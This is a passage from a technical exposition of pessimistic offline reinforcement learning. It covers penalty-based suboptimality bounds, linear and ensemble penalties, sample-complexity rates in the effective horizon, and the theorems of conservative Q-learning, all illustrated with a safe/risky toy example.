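The unpenalised bound of 2ε/(1−γ)² has two explicit horizon factors, and its ε is the largest error at any pair. The penalised bound has one explicit horizon factor and an average over the pairs the optimal policy visits. A table that has converged without a penalty also has a bound with a single factor, so for such a table the gain comes entirely from replacing the maximum by an average. In the example, that is the larger part of the improvement:

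| Bound on the loss | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| No penalty, any sequence of errors: 2/(1−γ)² times the largest error | 140 |
| No penalty, converged table: 2/(1−γ) times the largest error | 14 |
| With penalty: 2/(1−γ) times the average penalty under d* | 0.2 |

The single-policy coefficient C* is therefore the relevant measure of coverage. The average of b under d* is at most C* times its average under the data distribution, even when the learner has no access to C* or the optimal policy. Li and colleagues note that suppressing rarely recorded state-action pairs does little harm when the behaviour policy resembles the optimal one, because the optimal policy then avoids most of those pairs.

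Even so, the bound does not require the behaviour policy to be good. Suppose the data held 10,000 risky transitions with an average reward of 0.3 and only 100 safe ones. A behaviour policy with these frequencies has a value of about 3.02. The penalised rewards are 0.29 for risky and 0.4 for safe, so the learner chooses the safe action and achieves a value of 5. Jin and colleagues point out that pessimism can outperform the behaviour policy because data about poor actions do not make the bound worse.

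The horizon affects the bound through b as well as through the explicit factor, because b usually grows with the horizon. In the safe/risky problem, the learner knows the transitions and has to estimate only rewards between 0 and 1. If it also has to estimate the transitions, a mistake about the next state can change the backup by the difference between the states' values, which may be as large as 1/(1−γ). Chen and colleagues show that a penalty based on Hoeffding's inequality is then of order 1/((1−γ)√n). Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases both this penalty and the explicit factor tenfold, so the bound grows a hundredfold. The error ε in the unpenalised bound depends on the range of the values in the same way, so pessimism still removes a factor from the bound. Penalties that use the variance of the next state's value can be smaller.

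### A penalty for linear problems

Counting visits is useless when almost every state is new. Jin and colleagues therefore also work out the penalty for problems in which the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features φ(s,a). The learner fits each backup by ridge regression, which is least squares with a charge λ for large weights, and subtracts

b(s,a) = β · √( φ(s,a)ᵀ Λ^(−1) φ(s,a) ), where Λ = λI + Σ φ(s_i,a_i) φ(s_i,a_i)ᵀ

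The sum runs over the recorded pairs, with a separate Λ for each step of the task. Λ measures how much data there is in each direction of the feature space. If every state-action pair has its own feature, the square root becomes 1/√(N(s,a) + λ), so the count penalty is a special case.

With shared features, an action can have a small penalty without appearing in the data. Suppose there are three features, λ = 1, and the data contain 100 records of an action with features (1,0,0) and 100 of one with features (0,1,0). Each of these actions has a penalty of about 0.10β. An unrecorded action with features (0.5,0.5,0) has a lower penalty of 0.07β, because the data determine both weights that its value depends on. An action with features (0,0,1) has a penalty of β, since the data contain nothing about the third weight.

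Jin and colleagues also interpret the square root in terms of information. If one treats the unknown weights as random, the quantity under the root is approximately twice the information that one more observation of the pair would provide about them. The bound on the loss is therefore small when further observations along the optimal policy's path would provide little new information.

For the penalty to be an uncertainty quantifier, they set λ = 1 and

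β = c · d · H · √(log(2dHK/δ))

where K is the number of recorded trajectories and c is a constant. The factor H plays the part of the horizon in the Hoeffding penalty. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) uses a discounted version of the method, with 1/(1−γ) in place of H.

One factor of √d in β comes from reusing the same data at every step, because the proof must then cover every value function the algorithm might produce. Giving each step its own share of the trajectories removes this factor, but it leaves each regression with only K/H trajectories, which makes the square root about √H times as large. Splitting the data therefore helps only if the task has fewer steps than features.

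Jin and colleagues complement this with a lower bound. For any algorithm, there is a linear problem and a dataset on which the expected ratio between the loss and

Σ (average of √(φᵀ Λ^(−1) φ) at step h under the optimal policy), with the sum running over the H steps

is at least some fixed constant. Pessimistic value iteration loses at most 2β times this same sum, so no other algorithm can have a guarantee that is better by more than a factor of order β on all such problems.

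In the problem behind the lower bound, only the first action matters. It leads either to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step or to one that gives nothing. Two of the actions have unknown probabilities p₁ and p₂ of reaching the good state, and all the others have the smaller of the two. The learner must work out which of the two actions is better from a limited number of trials. With H = 20 and probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the wrong choice loses 0.1 × 19 = 1.9 in expected reward. Jin and colleagues call this part of the loss intrinsic because no penalty or other method can extract more information than the trials contain.

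### One invalid penalty is enough

The proof uses Q̂ ≤ TQ̂ at the pairs that the learned policy visits. Nobody knows in advance which pairs those will be, so the penalty b has to be valid at every pair. A penalty that is valid for most pairs can still fail badly, because the greedy policy tends to pick actions whose penalty is too small.

Suppose the safe/risky problem had twenty risky actions, each with four recorded rewards and a penalty of 0.5. The probability that at least one of them has four rewards of 1 is about 15%. Such an action would have a penalised reward of 0.5, just above the 0.49 for safe, so the learner would play it forever and lose 2. The formula for the bound still gives 0.2, but it does not apply because the error of 0.7 at this action exceeds its penalty. Larger penalties make such failures rarer.

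An estimate of the error may be meaningless far from the data. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which relies on the same discounted bound, treats its uncertainty estimate as reliable only in one region of the state-action space. Outside that region, it sets the penalty to the largest possible value, V_max. This penalty is always valid because both backups lie in a range no wider than V_max, but it makes the bound uninformative if the optimal policy spends much time outside the region.

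Methods based on neural networks often lack a proven penalty. Many train several models of the environment and subtract a multiple of the variance across their predictions. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) points out that this variance mixes a lack of data with the randomness of the environment. If an action's reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the reward remains random after a million trials, but its average is by then known almost exactly, so a valid penalty could be tiny.

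Agreement between models can also be misleading. If each model estimates the reward of the risky action from a random resample of the two recorded transitions, every estimate will be exactly 1. The variance across models is then zero, so the penalty is zero and the learner chooses the risky action.

### When the data miss the optimal policy

A valid penalty does not help if the dataset has too few records of the optimal policy's actions. In the dataset with 10,000 risky transitions, the learner chose safe when it had 100 safe transitions. With 22 or fewer safe transitions, the penalised reward for safe falls below 0.29, so the learner chooses risky and loses 2. Another million risky transitions would not change this. The unpenalised averages of 0.5 and 0.3 would have led to the right choice. A weaker penalty can avoid this particular loss, but it gives less protection elsewhere.

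If the data never include an action that the optimal policy needs, the problem also affects methods that aren't pessimistic. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) gives the example of a mediocre doctor who always uses the same treatment for certain patients. Even infinitely many of this doctor's records may not reveal the best policy.

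They measure the damage by adding an artificial state that gives no reward and that the agent can never leave. Every state-action pair missing from the data leads there. The bound on the loss of pessimistic value iteration then has one part that shrinks as the data grow and another, which they call the off-support gap, that does not. With rewards between 0 and 1, this gap is the expected number of steps the optimal policy would go without reward in the altered problem. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the optimal policy has a 10% chance of needing an unrecorded treatment at step 5. It would lose the rewards of steps 5 through 20 with probability 0.1, so the gap is 0.1 × 16 = 1.6.

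Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, states that if the concentrability coefficient is infinite, consistent improvement of the policy is impossible without further assumptions. The linear model is one such assumption, because it lets recorded actions provide information about unrecorded ones. Where no such assumption is credible, Steier advises estimating the coverage before using a learned policy and, if the coverage is poor, waiting for more data before deploying it.

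## How large the penalty must be, and what it costs in data

The amount of data a pessimistic learner needs depends on how large its penalty must be. In the tabular case, the number of transitions that guarantees a loss of at most ε grows as the fifth, fourth or third power of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), depending on the kind of penalty and whether the learner can reuse its data. At γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100, so each additional power multiplies the number of transitions by 100.

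### From a penalty to a sample size

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the Hoeffding penalty for a state-action pair with n records is b = 1/((1−γ)√n), and the loss is at most 2/(1−γ) times the average of b under d*.

In a dataset of N transitions, a pair has about N·μ(s,a) records, which is at least N·d*(s,a)/C* by the definition of C*. The optimal policy takes one action in each state, so we can write d*(s) for the share of its visits that go to state s. Then

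average of b under d* ≤ 1/(1−γ) · √(C*/N) · Σ √d*(s), with the sum running over the S states

The shares d*(s) add up to 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, their square roots add up to at most √S, which happens when the optimal policy visits all states equally often. Therefore

suboptimality ≤ 2/(1−γ)² · √(SC*/N)

and a loss of at most ε takes about SC*/((1−γ)⁴ε²) transitions, up to a constant. The number of actions does not appear, because only the penalties of the optimal actions enter the bound.

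For 100 states, C* = 1, γ = 0.99 and a target loss of 1 (the largest possible loss is 100), the formula gives 10¹⁰ transitions, ignoring constants and logarithms. The fifth power would give 10¹², and the third 10⁸.

### Why the first analysis split the data

This calculation assumes that the penalty is at least as large as the error of every backup. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees this only when the next-state values V do not depend on the transitions being averaged. A learner that reuses its data computes V from those same transitions, so the guarantee does not apply.

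Suppose an action leads to each of 1,000 next states with equal probability, and the dataset records it 100 times. If V is chosen before seeing the data and takes values between 0 and 1, its average over the recorded next states is typically within 0.05 of its true mean. But a V chosen after seeing the data could be 1 at every recorded next state and 0 at all others, in which case the recorded average would be 1 and the true mean at most 0.1.

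Rashidinejad and colleagues point out that a penalty that allows for every possible V must be about √S times as large, which multiplies the data requirement by S. They avoid this by using a fresh batch of data for each backup, which keeps V independent of the new transitions.

The algorithm runs for log(N)/(1−γ) rounds. With a million transitions and γ = 0.99, that means about 1,380 batches of roughly 720 transitions each. Ignoring the logarithm, each backup has only (1−γ)N transitions to work with, so the requirement rises to

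SC*/((1−γ)⁵ε²)

which is the rate that Rashidinejad and colleagues prove. Their algorithm also keeps a state's old value and action whenever the new batch does not give a higher value. Without this rule, the analysis would cost yet another horizon factor. They add that the splitting is there for the proof and that practical implementations do not need it.

### A penalty that uses the variance

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the next-state values, which can be as wide as 1/(1−γ). Bernstein's inequality also uses their variance, and it gives a penalty of about

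√(Var(V)/n) + 1/((1−γ)n)

The variance-based penalty of Li and colleagues, which appeared earlier in the contraction proof, is a Bernstein-style penalty. Suppose γ = 0.99, a pair has 10,000 records, and the next-state values have a standard deviation of 5. The Hoeffding penalty is then 100/100 = 1, while the Bernstein penalty is 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06.

At a single pair, the gain can be much smaller. If the next state is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, the variance is 2,500 and the Bernstein penalty is 0.51. But the variance cannot be this large at every step, because the return over the whole path never exceeds 100.

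To make this precise, write PV* for the average of V* over the next state when the agent takes the optimal action. The Bellman equation V* = r + γPV* gives PV* = (V* − r)/γ. Substituting this into the variance, P(V*²) − (PV*)², and dropping a term that only helps, we get

Var(V*) ≤ P(V*²) − V*²/γ² + 2rV*/γ²

The last term is at most 2/(γ²(1−γ)), since rewards are at most 1. The first two terms add up to at most −[V*² − γP(V*²)]/γ. When we average the bracket under d*, the contributions of all later steps cancel, leaving (1−γ) times the average of V*² over the starting states. That is never negative, so

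average of Var(V*) under d* ≤ 2/(γ²(1−γ))

At γ = 0.99 this limit is about 204, compared with the 2,500 that is possible at one step.

The Cauchy–Schwarz step now applies to the square roots of d*(s)·Var(s), whose sum is at most √S times the square root of this average variance. The average penalty is therefore of order √(SC*/((1−γ)N)), where Hoeffding gave √(SC*/N)/(1−γ). Multiplying by 2/(1−γ) and solving for N gives

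SC*/((1−γ)³ε²)

The actual penalty uses the learner's values V̂ in place of V*. Along the optimal policy's path, V̂ can be lower than its true backup by up to twice the penalty. This adds 4/(γ²(1−γ)) times the average penalty to the variance bound, so the average penalty appears on both sides of the inequality. On the right side, it is under a square root, multiplied by a factor that shrinks as N grows. Li and colleagues solve this inequality for the average penalty. The second part of the Bernstein penalty adds a loss of order SC*/((1−γ)²N), which falls faster with N than the main term.

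### Reusing every transition

To get the third power, the learner must use all its data in every backup, so the proof has to account for the dependence between V̂ and the estimated transitions. Li and colleagues do this with a leave-one-out argument. The recorded transitions out of a state s affect the values of all other states only through the value of s, which is a single number.

For each state s, the proof uses copies of the empirical MDP in which s always leads back to itself with some reward u. A copy contains none of the recorded transitions out of s, so its values are independent of them, and Bernstein's inequality applies. For one value of u, the copy has the same state values as the original empirical MDP.

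That u depends on the data, so the proof uses a grid of candidate values for u, spaced 1/N apart. By the contraction property, the copy with the nearest grid point has values within 1/((1−γ)N) of V̂. The inequality must hold for every grid point, but the penalty grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of grid points. With a million transitions and γ = 0.99, there are at most 200 million grid points, and the logarithm is 19. For a grid with the same spacing over all value functions on 1,000 states, the logarithm would be about 18,400.

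The copies are used only in the proof. The algorithm runs ordinary value iteration on the whole dataset with the Bernstein penalty. The guarantee covers every target loss up to the maximum, 1/(1−γ), and also holds with the clipped coefficient in place of C*. At γ = 0.99, it requires 10,000 times less data than the fifth-power bound. Li and colleagues credit data reuse with removing one horizon factor and the Bernstein penalty with removing the other.

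The data requirement grows with the number of states, S, while the number of transition probabilities is S² times the number of actions. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, there are 10 million transition probabilities, and the learner may meet the requirement with far too little data to estimate them. The backups need only the average next value at each state-action pair, which takes much less data to estimate than the full distribution of next states.

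### Why the third power is necessary

A matching lower bound shows that no method can improve on this rate. For γ of at least 2/3 and a target loss ε of up to 1/(42(1−γ)), Li and colleagues construct two decision problems and a data distribution that makes them hard to tell apart. With fewer than a constant times SC*/((1−γ)³ε²) transitions, where C* is again the clipped version, any algorithm loses more than ε on one of the two problems with probability at least 1/8.

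A simple case shows where three powers of the horizon can come from. Suppose a state gives a reward of 1 per step, and at each step the agent has a 1% chance of leaving it permanently and earning nothing afterwards. At γ = 0.99 the state is worth about 50. An estimate of the leaving probability from 10,000 records is typically off by 0.001, which changes the value by about 2.5. If γ is 0.999 and the leaving probability is 0.1%, the same number of records gives a typical value error of 79, which is 32 times as large. The horizon is ten times as long, and bringing the error back down to 2.5 takes about 1,000 times as much data.

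The two theorems give the same scaling for the required number of transitions but barely constrain the number itself. Li and colleagues give conservative constants of about 3 million for the upper bound and 1/25,088 for the lower bound, which differ by a factor of 76 billion.

Their experiment also suggests that a much smaller penalty can work. In it, a gambler bets on coin flips with a 45% chance of heads until he reaches 50 dollars, goes broke, or has made 100 bets. The proof for tasks of fixed length requires a constant of at least 16 in the penalty, but the experiment uses 0.05. With this constant, pessimistic value iteration did better than plain value iteration at all sample sizes from 54 to about 22,000. The pessimistic method's loss fell in proportion to the sample size raised to the power −0.502, close to the predicted −1/2.

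Data from an expert can be easier to learn from than these rates suggest. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that if C* exceeds 1 by no more than roughly 1/N, the loss of their algorithm falls as 1/N. Halving the loss then takes twice as much data, not four times as much. Their lower bound is

S/((1−γ)²N) + √(S(C*−1)/((1−γ)³N))

up to a constant, so its slower term disappears when C* = 1. For values of C* slightly above that range, their upper bound still contains C* where the lower bound has C*−1. They conjecture that the algorithm itself achieves the better dependence and that only the proof falls short. This doesn't conflict with the lower bound by Li and colleagues, since a dataset can have a clipped coefficient of 1 without coming from an expert.

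Users cannot determine in advance from these formulas whether a dataset is large enough, because C* is unknown and it may not be possible to estimate it from the data. Li and colleagues give an example with K recorded trajectories in which the behaviour policy takes one of two actions with probability 1/K. For large K, there is a 37% chance that this action never appears in the data. C* is K if this action is the better one and barely above 1 otherwise. The algorithm does not need to know C*, but users may be unable to follow advice to measure coverage before deployment.

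### Learning from one transition at a time

Value iteration on a dataset stores estimated transition probabilities. Q-learning in its original form only keeps the Q-table, reads the transitions one by one and updates a single entry each time. Shi, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to this method for tasks with H steps, and Yan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *The Efficacy of Pessimism in Asynchronous Q-Learning*, do so for discounted problems. In the discounted version, the n-th visit to (s,a) changes its entry to

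Q(s,a) ← (1−η)·Q(s,a) + η·[r + γV(s′) − b_n], with η = (H+1)/(H+n)

where H is now a multiple of the effective horizon, up to a logarithm.

This learning rate favours recent visits. Early targets use poor estimates of V(s′), and a plain average would keep them for too long. With H = 10 and 100 visits, a plain average gives half the weight to the first 50 targets, while this learning rate gives them less than 0.1%.

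The disadvantage is that only about n/H of the visits effectively count towards the average, so the Hoeffding penalty must grow from 1/((1−γ)√n) to about 1/((1−γ)^1.5·√n). With this larger penalty, the earlier calculation gives the fifth power again, even though the method never splits the data. Yan and colleagues note that a Bernstein penalty alone would not reach the best rate. It removes the factor from using the range of the values, but the learning rate still discards most of the older data.

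Variance reduction addresses this second problem. The learner keeps a reference function V̄, which is a copy of its value estimates from an earlier stage, and changes the target to

r + γ·[V(s′) − V̄(s′)] + γ·(average of V̄ over many recorded next states) − b

The second part can use an average that weights all its records equally, because V̄ stays fixed while the learner computes the average. The first part still relies on recent visits, but it varies little once V̄ is close to V. Suppose two equally likely next states have current values of 40 and 60 and reference values of 39 and 58. The current values have a standard deviation of 10, while their differences from the reference values, 1 and 2, have a standard deviation of 0.5.

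The reference needs regular updates to stay close. Yan and colleagues work in stages, each four times as long as the one before. They use a quarter of each stage to average the reference and the rest to update the Q-table. The last stage contains about three quarters of the data, so the short early stages waste little data. Shi and colleagues make each stage twice as long as the previous one, and their learner keeps the highest of three pessimistic estimates.

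Variance reduction lowers the discounted rate to the third power of the effective horizon, but only for large datasets, because the bound has other terms that shrink faster with N but dominate when N is small. In the table, the first group of rows covers discounted problems and the second covers tasks with H steps. All entries omit constants and logarithms.

| Method | Transitions needed | Dataset size from which the rate holds |
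|---|---|---|
| Value iteration, Hoeffding, fresh batches (Rashidinejad and colleagues) | SC*/((1−γ)⁵ε²) | Any |
| Value iteration, Bernstein, all data reused (Li and colleagues) | SC*/((1−γ)³ε²) | Any |
| Q-learning, Hoeffding (Yan and colleagues) | SC*/((1−γ)⁵ε²) | Depends on the mixing time |
| Q-learning, variance reduction (Yan and colleagues) | SC*/((1−γ)³ε²) | SC*/(1−γ)⁵, or more if mixing is slow |
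| Value iteration, Bernstein, H steps (Li and colleagues) | H⁴SC*/ε² | Any |
| Q-learning, Hoeffding, H steps (Shi and colleagues) | H⁶SC*/ε² | SC* |
| Q-learning, variance reduction, H steps (Shi and colleagues) | H⁴SC*/ε² | H⁶SC* |

At γ = 0.99, variance-reduced Q-learning reaches its best rate only after about 10¹⁰ · SC* transitions, when its loss is already 0.01 out of a possible 100. Value iteration with a Bernstein penalty has the same rate without this minimum number of transitions. For tasks with H steps, the amount of data required grows with one more power of the horizon, because each step can have its own transition probabilities and the learner must estimate H sets of them.

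The mixing time appears because Yan and colleagues allow the data to be one long trajectory, whose successive transitions are not independent. The mixing time is roughly the number of steps after which the agent's state no longer depends on where it started. For the Hoeffding version with 100 states and γ = 0.99, the extra terms do not dominate at any useful target loss if the mixing time is below about 5,000 steps.

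Earlier guarantees for Q-learning on such a trajectory require about 1/(μ_min(1−γ)⁴ε²) transitions, where μ_min is the share of the rarest state-action pair. This number grows more slowly with the horizon than the number for the pessimistic Hoeffding version, but it becomes infinite if the behaviour policy never takes some action. With a penalty, the missing data does no harm if the optimal policy does not take that action either.

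### Ensembles in place of counts

Methods that use neural networks often replace counts with an ensemble of Q-networks that start from different random weights. The networks learn similar values where data is plentiful and tend to extrapolate differently elsewhere. The learner uses their average minus a multiple of their standard deviation as a lower confidence bound. The standard deviation only estimates the error, so the sample-size theorems for tables do not apply.

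The learner can subtract the penalty when it computes training targets or only when it compares actions. In the first case, it computes a single pessimistic value for the next state and trains every network on it (shared targets). In the second, each network trains on its own next-state value (independent targets). Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) show in *Why So Pessimistic?* that shared pessimistic targets can make the estimates optimistic, and they recommend fully independent networks.

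Extrapolation can cause this reversal. Suppose each network behaves like a linear function of dose, the data contain doses 0 and 1, and the policy can choose dose 2. The prediction is then Q(2) = 2Q(1) − Q(0). If a penalty lowers the shared target at dose 0 by 1 and leaves the target at dose 1 unchanged, every network's prediction for dose 2 rises by 1. The spread between the predictions stays the same, so the penalty at dose 2 does not increase. If that penalty is less than 1, dose 2 scores higher than it would have without any penalties. Independent targets avoid this because the penalty never enters the training data and can only lower an action's score.

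The two methods also add up uncertainty differently. For example, a long path might pass through different state-action pairs at γ = 0.9, with network errors that are independent across pairs and have a standard deviation of 0.1 at each. If the penalty is one standard deviation, shared targets subtract 0.1 at every step, for a discounted total of 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1. With independent targets, each network's errors partly cancel along the path, so the final standard deviation, and therefore the penalty, is only 0.23. If the path instead returns to the same pair at every step, as in the safe/risky problem, the same error recurs and both methods subtract 1.

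## Conservative Q-learning: a penalty that needs no counts

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) needs neither counts nor an ensemble, because it changes the regression step. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a term to the loss that lowers the values of actions the learner might choose and raises the values of actions in the dataset. This amounts to a penalty that grows as an action becomes rarer relative to the others at the same state. The penalty can prevent severe overestimation, but it does not shrink as data accumulate, so it can also stop the learner from choosing a rare action even when the dataset is large enough to estimate that action's value precisely.

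### The objective and its update

Let T̂^π be the version of the dataset operator that evaluates a policy π, with an average over π's next actions in place of the maximum. Let ν(a|s) be a chosen distribution over actions (the paper calls it μ). In each round, the learner looks for the function Q that minimises

α · [average of Q(s,a) with actions from ν − average of Q(s,a) with the recorded actions] + ½ · average of [Q(s,a) − (T̂^πQ_k)(s,a)]²

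All three averages use the states in the dataset. The last is the usual regression on backed-up values, and the conservatism coefficient α weights the first two.

With a table, we can solve for the minimum by setting the derivative to zero. If μ(s) is the share of the data at state s, the pair (s,a) has a share of μ(s)π_β(a|s), and the condition is

α · μ(s) · [ν(a|s) − π_β(a|s)] + μ(s) · π_β(a|s) · [Q(s,a) − (T̂^πQ_k)(s,a)] = 0

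Dividing by μ(s)π_β(a|s) gives the update

Q_{k+1}(s,a) = (T̂^πQ_k)(s,a) − α · [ν(a|s)/π_β(a|s) − 1]

The penalty lowers the value of actions that ν chooses more often than the behaviour policy does, and adds at most α per backup to the value of actions that ν chooses less often.

In the safe/risky dataset, risky makes up 2 of 10,002 transitions. If ν always chooses risky, the ratio is 5,001, so α = 0.001 subtracts 5 from the value of risky in every backup and adds 0.001 to that of safe. The learner never has to compute this ratio, because a rare action has a small weight in the squared error and the same penalty therefore lowers its value more.

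### Which actions to push down

To evaluate a fixed policy, Kumar and colleagues set ν = π. To learn a policy, they let ν favour the actions with the highest current values, with a bonus for spreading its choices. The best ν is then proportional to exp(Q(s,a)), and the first average in the objective becomes that of

log Σ exp(Q(s,a)), with the sum running over actions

Rawat describes this expression as a soft maximum. The paper calls the resulting method CQL(H), and most of its experiments use it.

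Because ν now depends on the new Q-values, each update requires solving an equation for them. For the first backup in the safe/risky problem, the dataset averages are 0.5 for safe and 1 for risky. With α = 0.001, the new Q-values are 0.50 for safe and −0.42 for risky, and risky has probability 0.28 under ν.

Repeating this update still converges if every action appears in the data, because the whole update is then a γ-contraction. As with the variance-based penalty, this follows from two properties. First, raising some backed-up values and leaving the rest unchanged cannot lower any solution value. If it did, consider the action whose value fell furthest: its share under ν could not have grown, so neither could its penalty, and its value could not have fallen. Second, adding a constant to every backed-up value adds the same constant to every solution value, because ν does not change.

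With Q-learning backups, the values converge to 5.003 for the safe action and 4.08 for the risky one, so the greedy policy now chooses the safe action. The true optimal values are 5 and 4.8, respectively.

With continuous actions, the learner must estimate the log-sum-exp from samples. Kumar and colleagues use ten uniformly random actions and ten from the current policy at each state. The estimate becomes noisy when actions have many dimensions. A second version, CQL(ρ), uses the previous policy's actions instead. It trained more steadily on a simulated robotic hand with 24 degrees of freedom.

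### The geometric sum with a penalty inside

Consider a fixed policy π with ν = π. Averaging the bracket in the update over the policy's own actions gives the penalty on the value of a state:

D(s) = Σ π(a|s) · [π(a|s)/π_β(a|s) − 1] = Σ [π(a|s) − π_β(a|s)]² / π_β(a|s)

The second form shows that D is never negative and is zero only when the two policies agree. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2021) identifies D as the Pearson chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

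Let e(s) be the sampling error of the backup, also averaged over the policy's actions. At the fixed point, the learned value V̂ equals its own true backup plus e − αD. Subtracting the Bellman equation for V^π gives

V̂ − V^π = γP^π(V̂ − V^π) + e − αD

and therefore

V̂ − V^π = (I − γP^π)^(−1)(e − αD) = Σ γ^t · (P^π)^t · (e − αD)

Here P^π averages over next states. This is the same geometric sum of per-iteration errors as before, except that each iteration now contributes the sampling error minus the penalty. For the policy that always plays risky, e = 0.7 and αD = 5, so the error in the learned value is 10 × (0.7 − 5) = −43, and the policy's true value of 3 is learned as −40. For the policy that always plays safe, both terms are nearly zero and the learned value is 5.

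Kumar and colleagues give two theorems of this form. Theorem 3.1 covers an objective without the push-up on recorded actions. With probability at least 1−δ, it bounds every entry of the learned function:

Q̂^π ≤ Q^π − α · (I − γP^π)^(−1)[ν/π_β] + (I − γP^π)^(−1)[C · R_max / ((1−γ)√N(s,a))]

where R_max is the largest reward and C depends on δ. If α is large enough, no entry is too high.

Theorem 3.2 covers the full objective with ν = π. It replaces ν/π_β with the smaller D and bounds only the policy's average value at each state. Individual Q-values can be too high because the push-up term raises some of them.

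In Theorem 3.2, the main text bases the sampling error on the number of visits to a state, while the appendix sets α using the counts of state-action pairs. Only the state-action counts work for policies that favour rare actions. In the safe/risky dataset, the state has 10,002 visits, which would give an error of about 0.01, but the error for always playing risky is 0.7.

The push-up must also use the behaviour policy's own action frequencies. Suppose the dataset contains two actions equally often, but the learner pushes up the first with weight 0.9 and the second with weight 0.1. For a policy that plays them 70% and 30% of the time, the penalty is

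α · [0.7 × (0.7 − 0.9)/0.5 + 0.3 × (0.3 − 0.1)/0.5] = −0.16α

so each backup raises the policy's value. Kumar and colleagues prove that any push-up distribution other than π_β has a policy for which this happens.

### A penalised return and a safety guarantee

The sum also shows what a learner optimises when it searches for the policy with the highest penalised value. By Theorem 3.5, that policy maximises

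J(π, M̂) − α/(1−γ) · (average of D over the states that π visits in M̂)

where M̂ is the empirical MDP and J(π, M̂) is the policy's discounted return in it. CQL therefore discourages departures from the behaviour policy, although it never fits a separate model of that policy as many earlier methods do.

Theorem 3.4 shows that each update widens the gap between the Q-values of recorded and doubtful actions, because the penalty averages zero over the behaviour policy's actions and αD over those of ν. If α is large enough to outweigh earlier errors, the learned gap exceeds the true one. In the safe/risky problem, the true gap in favour of the safe action is 0.2, and the learned gap at α = 0.001 is 0.92.

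Theorem 3.6 compares the learned policy with the behaviour policy. With high probability, its true return is lower by at most

2 · [C_r/(1−γ) + γR_max·C_T/(1−γ)²] · (average of √(|A|·(D(s)+1)/N(s))) − (gain in the empirical MDP)

C_r and C_T are constants for the errors in rewards and transitions, |A| is the number of actions, and N(s) is the number of visits to s. The gain is at least α/(1−γ) times the average of D, because the behaviour policy has no penalty.

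The proof accounts for the behaviour policy's sampling error by doubling the learned policy's sampling error. This works at each individual state, but the two policies may visit different states. If the behaviour policy spends more time than the learned policy in states with little data, its error needs a separate term.

In the safe/risky problem, we can set C_r = 1, as with the 1/√n penalty, and C_T = 0 because the transitions are known. With α = 0.001, the best penalised policy plays risky 5% of the time. The theorem guarantees that this policy is at most 0.79 worse than the behaviour policy, and it is actually 0.1 worse.

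### What the guarantees assume

The tabular results require every action to appear in the data at every recorded state. If an action is missing, no squared error constrains its value, and the learner can always reduce the loss by lowering that value further. If ν is fixed and includes the action, the loss has no lower limit. The log-sum-exp gives the loss a lower limit, but no finite value for the missing action reaches it. Kumar and colleagues suggest restricting the values to a finite range. With continuous actions, almost every action is missing, so practical versions depend on how the network generalises between actions.

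Theorem 3.2 also assumes that α is large enough for the penalty to cover the sampling error e of one fixed policy, so α must be at least e/D. This ratio goes to infinity as the policy approaches π_β, because D goes to zero and e does not. In the safe/risky dataset, an α of 0.00014 is enough for a policy that always plays risky. A policy that plays risky twice as often as the data needs 1.4, and one that plays it 10% more often needs 77. The possible overestimates near π_β are tiny in this dataset, but no finite α rules them all out.

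A learner that optimises its policy after fixing α can cause larger overestimates. It may avoid the policy for which α was adequate and find a mixture with a much smaller penalty:

| α | How often the best penalised policy plays risky | Learned value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00014 | 36% | 5.89 | 4.29 |
| 0.001 | 5% | 5.13 | 4.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 5.01 | 4.99 |

No value of α makes the learned value a lower bound in this example. The penalty grows with the square of the policy's departure from π_β, so at the optimum it removes at most half of the apparent gain. The sampling error is larger than the whole apparent gain, so the penalty is too small to offset it. A larger α still reduces the overestimate by keeping the policy closer to the data.

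Kumar and colleagues address changing policies in Theorem 3.3. The theorem leaves out sampling error and guarantees a lower bound if the next policy stays close to the distribution proportional to exp(Q), so they use a low learning rate for the policy. A greedy policy can violate this condition. In the earlier example with the log-sum-exp, ν gives risky a probability of 28%, but the greedy policy never chooses it. Safe therefore gets a small bonus at every backup, and the learner estimates the policy's value as 5.003 when it is 5.

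For linear function approximation, Kumar and colleagues prove a lower bound on the value averaged over the dataset's states, provided that α is large enough to cover the fitting error as well. Their proof assumes the penalty is non-negative for every policy, which is true if the function class contains constant functions but can be false otherwise.

Suppose one state has two equally common actions, and the function gives them the values w and 2w. If π always plays the first action, the extra term in the loss is α · (w − 1.5w) = −0.5αw. Increasing w reduces this term, so the penalty raises the policy's value by 0.2α instead of lowering it.

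*On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) gives a guarantee for a related form of CQL. It assumes that the function class contains Q* and is Bellman complete, and that the data distribution is admissible, which here means that each state occurs in the data as often as the recorded transitions lead to it. This excludes the earlier hard problem, in which transitions led to Z but the data contained no transitions from Z.

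### A rare action with plenty of data

A second dataset for the one-state problem shows what a penalty based on action frequencies can miss. It contains 990,000 transitions with the safe action and 10,000 with another action that always gives a reward of 0.8. Always playing this other action is worth 8, compared with 5 for always playing safe and 5.03 for the behaviour policy.

If a policy plays the better action with probability p, its penalised return is

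10 · [0.5 + 0.3p − α · (p − 0.01)²/0.0099]

The maximum is at p = 0.01 + 0.001485/α, or at p = 1 if that value exceeds 1. With α = 0.01, the learner plays the better action only about 16% of the time, for a true value of about 5.5. With α = 0.001, it always plays the better action, for a true value of 8.

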